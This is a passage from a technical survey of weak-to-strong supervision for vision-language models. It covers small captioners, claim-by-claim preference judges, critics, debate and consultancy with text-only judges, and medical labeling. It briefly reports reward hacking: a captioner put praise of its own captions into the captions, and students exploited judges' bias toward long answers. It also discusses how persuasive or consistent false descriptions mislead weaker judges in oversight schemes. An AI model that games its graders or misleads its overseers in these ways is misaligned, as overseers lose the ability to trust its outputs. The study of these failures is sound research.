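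To get past the plateau, the team tuned a captioner on a million question-and-answer examples about where objects are in 3D scenes. Training on its captions raised the average across eight benchmarks to 64.0. As with SAM 3's verifiers, further progress came from information the labeler had previously lacked.

### Captioners smaller than the model they serve

Fang and colleagues also used captions from eight-billion-parameter models to train a 40-billion-parameter one. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the larger model scored 47.9%, compared with 38.3% for their best eight-billion-parameter model. The larger model had a much bigger language model and a different image encoder, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of the captions.

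More recent captioners are smaller still. *CapRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter captioner, scoring each caption by how well a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone. Pretraining on five million images labeled by this captioner improved results on 12 benchmarks. A follow-up, *CapRL++* (2026), compared models trained on different sets of captions for the same images. Models trained on its small captioner's text did more than 2% better than the others, so the choice of images cannot explain the gain.

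In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) used a three-billion-parameter captioner to write pretraining text for a vision-language model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model performed better on average than one pretrained on captions from GPT-4V, a much stronger captioner. A captioner's overall ability can therefore be a poor guide to how useful its captions are for training.

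However, the small captioner had learned from stronger models. For each training image, five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote captions. Gemini then listed what the small captioner had missed or got wrong compared with the majority of these captions, and a language model checked new captions against this list. The student trained on the finished captions therefore received some of the larger models' knowledge indirectly.

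When Huang and colleagues replaced the detailed list with a single overall score for each caption from a vision-language model, the small captioner learned to include praise for its captions in the captions themselves. In one setting, its captions beat the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time.

These comparisons show that a small captioner can produce better training data than a large one. The experiments compare students trained on different captions only with one another, so they don't measure how far a student surpassed its captioner.

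### Using weak captions as a checklist

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as weak-to-strong and scores the captioner and the student on the same tests. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, wrote a reference caption for each of about 29,000 images. A copy of the same model then practiced captioning through reinforcement learning. A separate vision-language model compared each of the copy's captions with the reference, checked their differences against the image, and took off points for errors and omissions.

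Their argument for why a poor reference is enough treats it as a random sample of the facts in the picture. Suppose there are *N* facts, the reference mentions *m* of them, and the new caption states *c* of them correctly. The chance that the new caption covers the whole reference is:

*c*/*N* × (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*c* − *m* + 1)/(*N* − *m* + 1)

Suppose a caption could state 20 facts, and the reference mentions three of them. A caption with 10 correct facts has a 10.5% chance of including all three, and one with 15 has a 39.9% chance. The captioner can't predict which facts the reference will contain, so stating more correct facts improves its chance of covering them.

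A real reference reflects the biases of the model that wrote it, so it isn't a random sample. If Qwen3-VL-8B tends to omit the background, its references will too, and the student will lose no points for omitting it.

The student nevertheless improved on its captioner. The scores are averages from two automated tests of accuracy and coverage:

| Model | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote the references | 77.9 | 69.2 |
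| Trained to copy its own best captions | 77.7 | 68.0 |
| Trained with the full method | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Full method without the references | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Full method without the image check | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Second round, with references from the improved model | 83.5 | 73.7 |

This is the clearest case of a model surpassing the captioner that supervised it, although the two began as the same model. The second round helped less than the first on both tests and lowered precision on DecapBench by 1.4 points.

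People also ranked the second-round model's captions above those of four larger systems, including GPT-5.4. The second-round model's captions averaged about 1,500 words, at least three times as long as the others, which makes omissions less likely. The comparison did not include the original Qwen3-VL-8B, so the only evidence that the student surpassed its own captioner is automated scoring.

The weak captions contributed more than the image check. Without them, the student barely improved, while without the image check it kept most of its gain on CapMAS and more than half on DecapBench. The captions may help because real details recur across captions more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement with a reference favors the real ones. But a model trained to reproduce the captions did slightly worse than the model that had written them, even when Lu and colleagues picked the best of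 eight for each image.

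## Feedback from smaller or equal models for multimodal assistants

A supervisor can also train a student by judging its answers, rather than writing text for it to copy as a captioner does. In preference training, a vision-language model writes two answers to the same question about an image, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. Developers use this method to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that can discuss images with people. The judge can be a person or another model.

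Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was before training:

reward(*y*) = *β* × log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the model now gives answer *y*, *p*₀(*y*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to that copy. Training widens the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

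Feedback from smaller or equal models usually targets hallucination, in which an assistant describes things that aren't in the image, such as a fork when the image shows only an empty plate. A weak model should be better suited to judging hallucination than overall quality, because it can check the image for the fork. In text, Burns and colleagues got their poorest results when weak models judged which chatbot reply people would prefer.

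### Checking an answer one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, wanted to train assistants without people or a stronger proprietary model as the judge. Open models are poor at rating whole answers, so the team gave them a simpler job:

1. The student answers the same question several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. The answers then share a style and differ mainly in content.
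2. A small text model splits each answer into single factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. The labeler, a vision-language model, answers each question from the image. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The team discards ties and keeps at most two pairs per question.
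5. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes new answers for the next round. There were four rounds, with 4,000 questions each.

Counting rejected claims favors short answers, which contain fewer claims to reject. The team therefore dropped pairs whose preferred answer was too short, until preferred and rejected answers differed in average length by less than one word. Scoring answers by the share of rejected claims worked worse. Human evaluators agreed with 83% of the resulting pairs, compared with 97% for the count, and the student invented objects in 27% of its descriptions instead of 13%. The share probably worked worse because padding an answer with safe claims lowers it without removing any errors.

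In one experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected. Those answers were more accurate, but the student trained on them invented objects in 25.7% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% when both answers in each pair were its own. They suspect that the student learned superficial differences between the human and machine text.

### Who labeled for whom

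The team tried two arrangements. LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, labeled answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, and the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM labeled its own. The table shows the share of detailed descriptions that mention an object not in the image, the share of 146 answers in which people found a hallucination, and the score on MMStar, a test of general ability.

| Model | Invented objects | Hallucinations found by people | MMStar |
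|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, before training | 54.5% | 67.1% | 33.3 |
| After feedback from LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5% | 44.5% | 35.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the labeler | 12.6% | 53.4% | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, before training | 19.4% | 52.7% | 39.7 |
| After feedback from itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 40.9 |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | 13.6% | 45.9% | 50.4 |

The 7B student ended up hallucinating less than its labeler, although the labeler is much stronger on MMStar. This shows that a student can surpass its labeler on the skill being judged, but it is not weak-to-strong generalization. OmniLMM's result is closer, since no stronger model processed the images, although the text model that split the answers was trained on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B.

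### Why a rough judge can be good enough

Suppose two answers make ten claims each, with one false claim in the first and four in the second. The judge is wrong about one claim in five, at random. On average, it rejects 2.6 claims in the first answer and 4.4 in the second. It ranks the two answers correctly 77% of the time, ties them 13% of the time and ranks them incorrectly 10% of the time. Excluding ties, it ranks 89% of pairs correctly. A model that is right about each claim 80% of the time would write ten correct claims in a row only 11% of the time.

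The judge therefore only needs to identify which claims are false somewhat more often than not, even if it can't write a good answer itself, because the errors in its judgments partly cancel.

When Yu and colleagues had the 34B labeler rate whole answers without splitting them first, human evaluators agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, down from 96.7% with splitting. The 7B student then invented objects in 53.1% of its descriptions, barely better than before training. With splitting and the same amount of data, it did so in 20.6%.

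### GPT-4V as the judge

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger judge, which is the more common approach. Twelve vision-language models responded to about 82,000 questions and instructions, and GPT-4V rated the responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In a sample of comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human judges 76% of the time, as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

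The student, Qwen-VL-Chat, became a model called Silkie. Its score on the perception part of MME, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 1,439 to 1,540, and the model also improved on mathematics and college-level questions. This is ordinary supervision by a stronger model, since GPT-4V's own answers averaged 4.70 out of 5 in the ratings and Qwen-VL-Chat's averaged 3.90.

Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated less after training on feedback from LLaVA-NeXT than after training on the same amount of feedback from GPT-4V, the stronger judge. It invented objects in 20.6% of its descriptions with LLaVA-NeXT's feedback and 37.9% with GPT-4V's. But GPT-4V had rated whole answers from a mixture of models, so the two datasets differed in their answers and feedback method as well as in the judge.

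### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding methods, the student judges its own outputs. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes some methods that use the model's confidence as the reward and others that have the model verify its own solutions. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) has the model score each sentence as it writes, then corrects the score with a separate measure of how well the sentence matches the image.

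Another option is to train a specialist critic. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained 7B and 72B critics on 113,000 example judgments, most with scores or explanations from GPT-4o. Each critic then judged answers from a student of its own size. The student wrote five answers to each question, the critic compared all 20 ordered pairs, and the student trained on the best and worst answers.

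The experiment included a control in which the untrained 7B model judged itself:

| Judge for the 7B student | Hallucination test | Visual chat | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 90.7 | 54.0 |
| The same model, untrained as a critic | 3.79 | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| The 7B critic | 3.91 | 100.3 | 67.3 |

Higher scores are better on all three tests. The untrained judge produced more than four-fifths of the critic's gain on these tests and on two of the three others. Training the critic on GPT-4o's judgments therefore added fairly little to the gain, even though it made the critic a clearly better judge. On a sample of human comparisons without ties, the critic agreed with people 72.2% of the time and the untrained judge 64.0%.

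Combining 20 comparisons probably removed many of the untrained judge's random errors. But GPT models grade these tests, so some of the gain could also come from a style that AI judges rate highly.

### An image generator that learns from criticism

Models that can both interpret and generate images tend to be better at interpreting them. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap "conduction aphasia", after a disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it. A model with this gap might be able to improve the images it generates by assessing them.

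*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trains the image generator Qwen-Image-2512 with feedback from a fixed critic, Qwen3-VL-8B. For example, if the prompt asks for two red cups and the picture shows three, the critic points out the mistake and the software writes a new prompt that stresses exactly two. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the generator, and its only advantage over the student is that it receives this new prompt, which reflects the criticism. The student is the generator itself. It receives only the original prompt and learns to make the same changes to the noisy image as the teacher at each step.

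On GenEval, which checks whether pictures have the right objects, counts, colors and positions, the score rose from 0.747 to 0.808. Using a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as the critic raised it to 0.882, more than double the gain. The quality of the critic appears to limit how much the generator can improve.

The method was less reliable on harder tasks. With the Qwen critic, the score on the newer GenEval2 fell from 32.9 to 32.4, and accuracy at drawing text fell from 0.771 to 0.761. The team then added a check in which the generator redraws the picture from the new prompt, and the pair enters training only if the critic accepts the result. With this check and some other changes to the training settings, all three scores improved, to 0.818, 35.1 and 0.790. The critic accepted only 20% to 34% of the attempts.

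On the newer Qwen-Image-2.1, feedback raised the GenEval2 score from 13.3 to 39.4. In a control experiment, a second student learned from prompts that a rewriting tool had expanded without seeing any picture, and its score rose from 13.5 to 32.4. Training without a critic therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the final gain, although feedback worked much faster. GenEval2 uses a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to grade the pictures, so the critic and the test may miss the same errors. The GenEval result is more independent because that test uses an object detector and other tools.

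### How much the judge's size matters

A direct test of weak-to-strong feedback would keep the student fixed and vary the judge, including judges weaker than the student. Yu and colleagues compared two judges with LLaVA 1.5 7B as the student, but both judges were larger than the student. With claim-by-claim checking in both cases, the 34B judge reduced invented objects by 33.9 percentage points and the 12B judge by 21.5, or 63% as much.

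Both judges were larger than the student, however, and the 12B judge was not clearly weaker than the 34B one. It scored 86.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions about images, while the 34B judge scored 81.4%. It is unclear why the 12B judge's feedback was still worse. Training on feedback from this judge, OmniLMM, also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 13B, which has slightly more parameters than OmniLMM. But the 13B model was probably not the stronger of the two, because the 7B version of LLaVA 1.5 began with far more hallucination than OmniLMM.

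Other studies suggest that larger models are only slightly better judges. Xiong and colleagues' 72B critic agreed with people 73.6% of the time, 1.4 points more than their 7B critic. In text, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared judges with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) ran the same reinforcement learning pipeline with preferences from different judges: Gemini 2.0 or one of two small open models. A separate model trained on the small Phi-3.5's preferences gave better rewards than Phi-3.5 did when prompted directly. The trained model smoothed out some of the noise in Phi-3.5's judgments, which is the basic weak-to-strong effect.

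None of these experiments has a strong ceiling, so PGR cannot be calculated. For text, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) sets up the full comparison, using human preferences as the correct labels. Human preferences would make a poor ceiling for hallucination in image descriptions. LLaVA 1.5 7B invented objects in 28.5% of its descriptions after training on a set of human corrections, and in 10.1% after training on RLAIF-V's feedback on the same questions. Yu and colleagues point out that the human annotators had corrected answers from other models, which make different mistakes. A fair ceiling would need people to check the student's own claims.

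### Long answers, shared errors and lost skills

Judges have biases that a student can learn to exploit. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a bias toward length by always marking the longest answer as the best. After training on these labels, Qwen-VL-Chat's MME perception score fell from 1,439 to 1,334 and its cognition score from 363 to 249. But its score on MM-Vet, which is graded by a GPT model, rose by about a point, so a model-graded test can fail to show the damage. Some developers try to prevent this bias through the judge's instructions. For example, the prompt in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) tells the judge not to reward verbosity for its own sake. Judges can also be biased by the order of the answers. *MJ1* (2026) reports a judge that chose the first answer about twice as often as the second until training corrected the bias.

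Errors that the judge shares with the student are harder to remove. If a model tends to see a fork beside every plate, it may write "fork" in its answer and then say "yes" when asked whether there is one. The false claim is then accepted, and using more samples or more claims doesn't help. *Agent0-VL* (2025) notes that models judging their own visual reasoning in text often hallucinate in the evaluation too, and gives its model external tools for checking. OmniLMM's large improvement from its own feedback shows that it could recognize some of its errors when judging, but people still found hallucinations in 35.6% of its answers afterwards.

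Judges are also much better at some subjects than others. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where guessing would score 50%, a 90-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better answer 77% of the time on questions about image content, but only 53% to 56% of the time on reasoning and 52% on safety. Checking an answer claim by claim suits questions about image content better than reasoning, because a mathematical argument can contain only true statements and still not support its conclusion.

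A judge's accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful its feedback is. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) used no human labels to build a judge that reduced caption hallucination by 5.1 points on a standard measure, even though the judge was less accurate on a benchmark for judges than the version it replaced.

Finally, a student can hallucinate less and get worse at other things. Yu and colleagues concluded from the rise in MMStar that their method does not sacrifice other abilities. Xiong and colleagues tested more widely, comparing versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B that had learned from different judges:

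| Feedback | Hallucination test | MMStar | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 33.3 | 1,511 | 31.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.04 | 35.4 | 1,363 | 26.7 |
| Calibrated self-rewarding | 1.96 | 33.6 | 1,524 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 2.07 | 34.2 | 1,500 | 32.2 |

RLAIF-V had by far the largest effect on hallucination, but it was the only one of the three to lower scores on MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills such as recognition, reading text and mathematics. It did improve scores on MMStar. UniEvo-VL had a milder version of this problem. It improved mainly on prompts that the generator had handled badly, while scores on the easier ones fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. Some pictures also took on muted colors and plain backgrounds, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the critic's instructions to favor realism.

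## Supervisors that cannot see the image

Nearly all the supervisors so far were weak in ability, because they saw the same images as their students but were worse at interpreting them. A supervisor can also be weak in access, meaning that it lacks information the student has. For example, a master mechanic who hears an engine problem described over the telephone has the ability to diagnose it but can't inspect the engine. People who supervise very capable AI systems may be weak in both ways, since they can't look at everything a system has processed and may not understand all of it.

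AlexNet and a text-only model make different kinds of errors. AlexNet mislabels a photograph because it misinterprets the pixels. A text-only model cannot distinguish between images with the same description, so it can only guess at details the description omits.

### Conversations written from captions

In early 2023, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted only text. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) notes that no strong model that accepted images was publicly available as a teacher. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues used the text-only GPT-4 as the teacher. For each COCO photograph, they gave it several human-written captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers as if it could see the picture. From captions about people loading luggage into an SUV, it wrote a question about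 the challenge they faced and answered that they had to fit everything in the car.

GPT-4 wrote 158,000 training samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning. The student, LLaVA, combined CLIP's image encoder with Vicuna, an open language model. The team first trained a layer connecting the two on 595,000 captioned images, then trained that layer and Vicuna on GPT-4's samples.

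LLaVA's main test had 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs. Text-only GPT-4 wrote reference answers from the captions and bounding boxes, then graded both those and LLaVA's answers. LLaVA's grade was 21.5% of GPT-4's without the new data, 73.8% after training on the conversations alone and 85.1% after training on all three kinds of data. On 60 harder questions about more varied images, LLaVA scored 67.3%, compared with 38.1% for BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model.

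LLaVA's ability to see came from CLIP and the captioned images, since GPT-4 did not see the images itself. GPT-4's text taught LLaVA to use that ability in conversation. But GPT-4 was a much stronger language model than Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, so this is not weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense. We also can't tell from the scores whether LLaVA surpassed its supervisor, because the same text-only model wrote the training data and the reference answers and graded the results. If LLaVA correctly mentioned something that the text description of an image left out, the grader couldn't confirm it.

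### When the writer guesses

GPT-4 sometimes wrote text that contradicted the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows examples in LLaVA's training data, and *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that automatic filters can't easily remove these errors.

Whether a student learns to repeat such guesses should depend on how often the captions supply the answer. Suppose GPT-4 mentions the color of every dog and writes "brown" whenever the captions give no color. If the captions give the color of two-thirds of the black dogs, GPT-4 labels most of them correctly, and the student can learn to call them black. If the captions give it for only a third, GPT-4 labels most of them "brown", and the student learns to do the same, even if its image encoder can easily tell the colors apart. For details that captions never mention, the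 labels contain no information about the image, and the student learns to state whatever is most plausible.

A student can also learn to hallucinate from true captions if they include details its image encoder can't make out, such as the words on a distant sign. Sun and colleagues argue that training on such text teaches a model to speculate, because the writer doesn't know what the model can perceive.

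An obvious remedy is to have a model that can see the image write new training data. *To See is to Believe* did this for the same kind of student, using GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Mixing in the old LLaVA data, which a text-only model wrote, improved the overall results further.

### Captions for a judge that can see

Sun and colleagues used captions to help a reward model that already received the image. They trained LLaVA on human preferences, with people choosing the less hallucinated of two answers in 10,000 pairs. The reward model learned from these choices to score new answers, but it often could not detect hallucinations even with the image. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave it written facts about the image, such as the five human captions that come with each COCO photograph.

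These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter student. Higher is better on both tests:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (hallucination) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Reward model without captions | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Reward model with captions | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Without captions, the student gained seven points in its general score but hallucinated as much as before. Sun and colleagues explain that it had learned to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. The full method reduced hallucination too, but it also penalized long answers and wrong answers to questions with a known solution, so the captions may not account for the whole reduction. The hallucination test also has only 96 questions.

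Text-only GPT-4 graded both tests. For the hallucination test, it also received the names of the objects in the image and a correct answer written by a person. In a check on two models' answers, it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. A grader that can't see the image can therefore be reliable if it has a good enough description. But someone who can see the image has to write that description, and in the cases that matter most for supervision, it may be available only from the models being supervised.

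### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one proposal for using such witnesses. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims. Consultancy is a simpler alternative in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with a judge that answers without help. The study sampled 128 questions, each with two possible answers, from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the arguments, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, served as judges.

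| Questions | What the judge lacked | Debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| About an article | The article, and for three judges also ability | Better for every judge except the weakest |
| Without a source text | Ability, for three judges | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for the other two |
| About an image | Nothing | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

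The image questions came from MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. The judge saw the same images as the debaters and was the same model, so these questions don't test a judge with less access or less ability than the debaters. According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods on these questions, although the appendix suggests that its difference from debate was not significant. Consultancy was also at a disadvantage by design, since the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

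Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant defended the answer it favored, which was correct for 71% of the image questions. Judges tended to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

The article questions test the effect of limited access, because the judge couldn't read the article. With Gemini 1.5 Pro in every role, this was the judge's only disadvantage, and debate improved its accuracy. On questions without a source text, the same judge had no disadvantage, and debate made it less accurate. These results suggest that debate helps a judge mainly by supplying missing information.

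Debaters could also quote the article, and software checked that each quote was genuine. Kenton and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with one of these sets, verified quotes alone helped the judge more than quotes combined with arguments. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from letting the judge read parts of the article. Every judge did best when it read the whole article, so debate only partly made up for the missing access. A text-only judge has no equivalent of a verified quote for images.

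### Two vision-language models and a text-only judge

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested a judge that had no access to the image. The paper drew its debaters from four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and its questions from MMMU, MathVista (mathematics with figures) and MME (yes-or-no questions about images).

1. Two models answer the same question. If they agree, there is no debate.
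2. If they disagree, each argues for its own answer over two rounds, citing what it observes in the image. Each also writes a general description of the image.
3. The judge, a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, reads the question, the arguments and both descriptions.
4. The judge rates each claim for relevance, plausibility and detail, checks it against the debater's own description, and chooses an answer.

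The table covers only the disputed questions. The first column of figures shows how often each model was right in its disputes, and the other two show how often the judge was right in them.

| Disputes involving | Model's own answer | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
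| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |

Molmo-O was the least accurate of the four models on every dataset, so a judge could do much better than Molmo-O just by siding with its opponent. The rise from 30.7% to 59.3% therefore does not mean that debate made Molmo-O a better model.

A fairer comparison is with always trusting the better model, although someone without any correct labels might not know which model that is. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate on all three datasets, so trusting it in each of its disputes would have given 55.0%. Debate raised this to 60.5%, a useful but much smaller gain of 5.5 points, and consultancy was only 0.6 points behind debate. The published averages don't allow the same comparison for disputes between the other models. Adhikari and Lapata also report that results got worse when one debater was far more accurate than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O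 on MME.

Adhikari and Lapata describe the judge as a weaker model that supervises stronger ones, but it was probably weaker only in that it could not see the image. It had more than four times as many parameters as each debater and was trained to reason at length. Its own reasoning could account for part of the gain, especially on college-level questions and mathematics. Testing a judge with a small language model would show whether debate also works when the supervisor cannot see the image and is also worse at reasoning.

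### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an explanation, as if by someone who could see the image, much as GPT-4 had done for LLaVA. They trained two students on these explanations: LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates, and LLaVA-OneVision, which had. They tested each student on a dataset left out of the training.

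| Student | Training | MMMU | MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 33.5% | 69.1% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Consultancy verdicts | 33.3% | 59.3% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Debate verdicts | 36.6% | 75.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 46.4% | 74.6% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Consultancy verdicts | 47.7% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Debate verdicts | 51.1% | 82.1% | 69.4% |

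Training on debate verdicts improved both students on every dataset, even though the judge was wrong in roughly four out of ten disputes. Because the test questions came from other datasets, the students must have learned something more general than the training answers, such as how to work through a question about an image.

The students may simply have picked up the larger model's style of reasoning. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the same 32-billion-parameter model also wrote the consultancy explanations. There were about twice as many of those, yet they helped much less and lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME by almost 10 points. No student was trained on correct answers to the same questions, so there is no strong ceiling and PGR can't be calculated.

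### What a text-only judge can detect

A text-only judge can detect when a debater contradicts itself. In one of Adhikari and Lapata's examples, a debater counted the cars in a picture it had described as showing only clouds and sky. The judge rated that debater's claims low and sided with its opponent.

Detecting a contradiction doesn't always reveal the right answer, however. Another debate was about a map on which darker states had more hospital beds. In the first round, one debater claimed that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other claimed the opposite. In the second, each adopted the other's claim but kept defending its original answer. A careful judge would conclude that neither debater was reliable, but it still couldn't determine which state was darker.

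A false description is harder to catch when it is detailed and consistent, and Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that hallucinates can mislead the judge. If both debaters make the same mistake, the judge has nothing to compare it with. If that mistake leads them to the same wrong answer, no debate takes place. Models with similar training may often share such errors, and better reasoning by the judge would not reveal them.

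### Questions that don't need the image

A text-only judge can also be right because the question's text is enough to answer it. Liu and colleagues found an early example with ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. When LLaVA and text-only GPT-4 disagreed, GPT-4 was given both answers and made the final choice. This raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.5%, including a gain on questions that came with an image. Liu and colleagues explain that some of these questions don't require the image.

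Later tests show that models can often answer questions about an image without seeing it. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models on popular benchmarks without the images. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, they were right 66.7% of the time. Sometimes only one of the answer options was plausible, and other questions asked for facts that a language model has already learned in training. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though this count includes lucky guesses.

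Questions can be written so that they depend on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark where removing the images lowered accuracy on the basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage points. On the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no and said the director was too far away, though it had no evidence of this. A text-only judge could easily mistake this explanation for an observation.

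Experiments with text-only judges need a control in which the judge answers from the question alone. Kenton and colleagues included one for their article questions. Adhikari and Lapata do not report one, so it is unclear how much their judge learned from the debates and how much it already knew.

### Judges that have the image but barely use it

Giving a judge the image may not change its decision. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) had six vision-language models choose the better of two answers, with and without the image. The image improved accuracy by about four percentage points at most. For GPT-4o, the difference was one point on one benchmark and three on the other.

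The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer. They were much less accurate when that answer was wrong, even though they could see the image and often got the question right when asked directly. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version.

It can be hard to tell whether a judge is ignoring the image or just can't see it well enough. A common test is to change a detail in the image and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that the verdict will also stay the same if the judge can't make out the detail, so the test can underestimate how much a judge relies on the image.

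Text can sway a judge even when the judge uses the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images. Adding a plain justification to each answer reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the justifications made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The judges were usually worse at this when given blank images instead, so they were not ignoring the images.

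This may help explain why consultancy often misleads judges. A consultant makes a plausible case for only one answer, whereas a debate includes a plausible case for each, so judges' general tendency to accept an answer that comes with an argument should partly cancel out. Cai and colleagues did not test debates, but they found that deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain justifications. A consultant could therefore mislead a judge unintentionally, just by explaining a mistake clearly.

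## Medical imaging models trained on non-expert or single-reader labels

In medicine the weak supervisor is often a person, as in the problem that Burns and colleagues wanted to study. Doctors often disagree about the same scan, and hospitals hold large archives of scans that only one doctor has read. Some developers train models on those doctors' labels. Others use programs that extract labels from written reports without using the images.

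The students are mostly ordinary image networks, many of them pretrained on everyday photographs, and they start with no more medical knowledge than their supervisors. Any advantage over a single doctor comes mainly from training on labels from many doctors.

### Readers, panels and reference standards

A reader is someone who interprets medical images, and a single-reader label is one reader's judgment of one image. A consensus panel combines several readers' judgments, either by majority vote or by adjudication, in which the readers discuss disagreements until they agree. The reference standard is whatever researchers treat as the truth when they score a model. The best reference standards use information from outside the image, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the suspicious spot.

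If three readers each judge 85% of scans correctly, with two possible answers and independent errors, their majority vote is right on 93.9% of scans. All three are right on 61.4%, and exactly two are right on 32.5%. A model can get a similar benefit from one label per scan if many readers share the work, because similar scans get labels from different people and the model learns the answer that most of them give.

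Errors that all readers share don't cancel out. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumor so faint that every reader misses it, and each reader is right on 94.4% of the rest. Each reader is 85% accurate overall, but a majority vote of three is right only 89% of the time, and no panel could exceed 90%. A model trained on their labels learns to miss the faint tumors too.

If the test labels come from the same readers, the test won't reveal errors the model has learned from them. In this example, a perfect model would agree with one reader's test labels 85% of the time, while a model that missed every faint tumor but was otherwise correct would agree 95% of the time. To show that a model surpasses its labelers, a study must therefore score both against a more accurate reference.

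### Grading photographs of the eye

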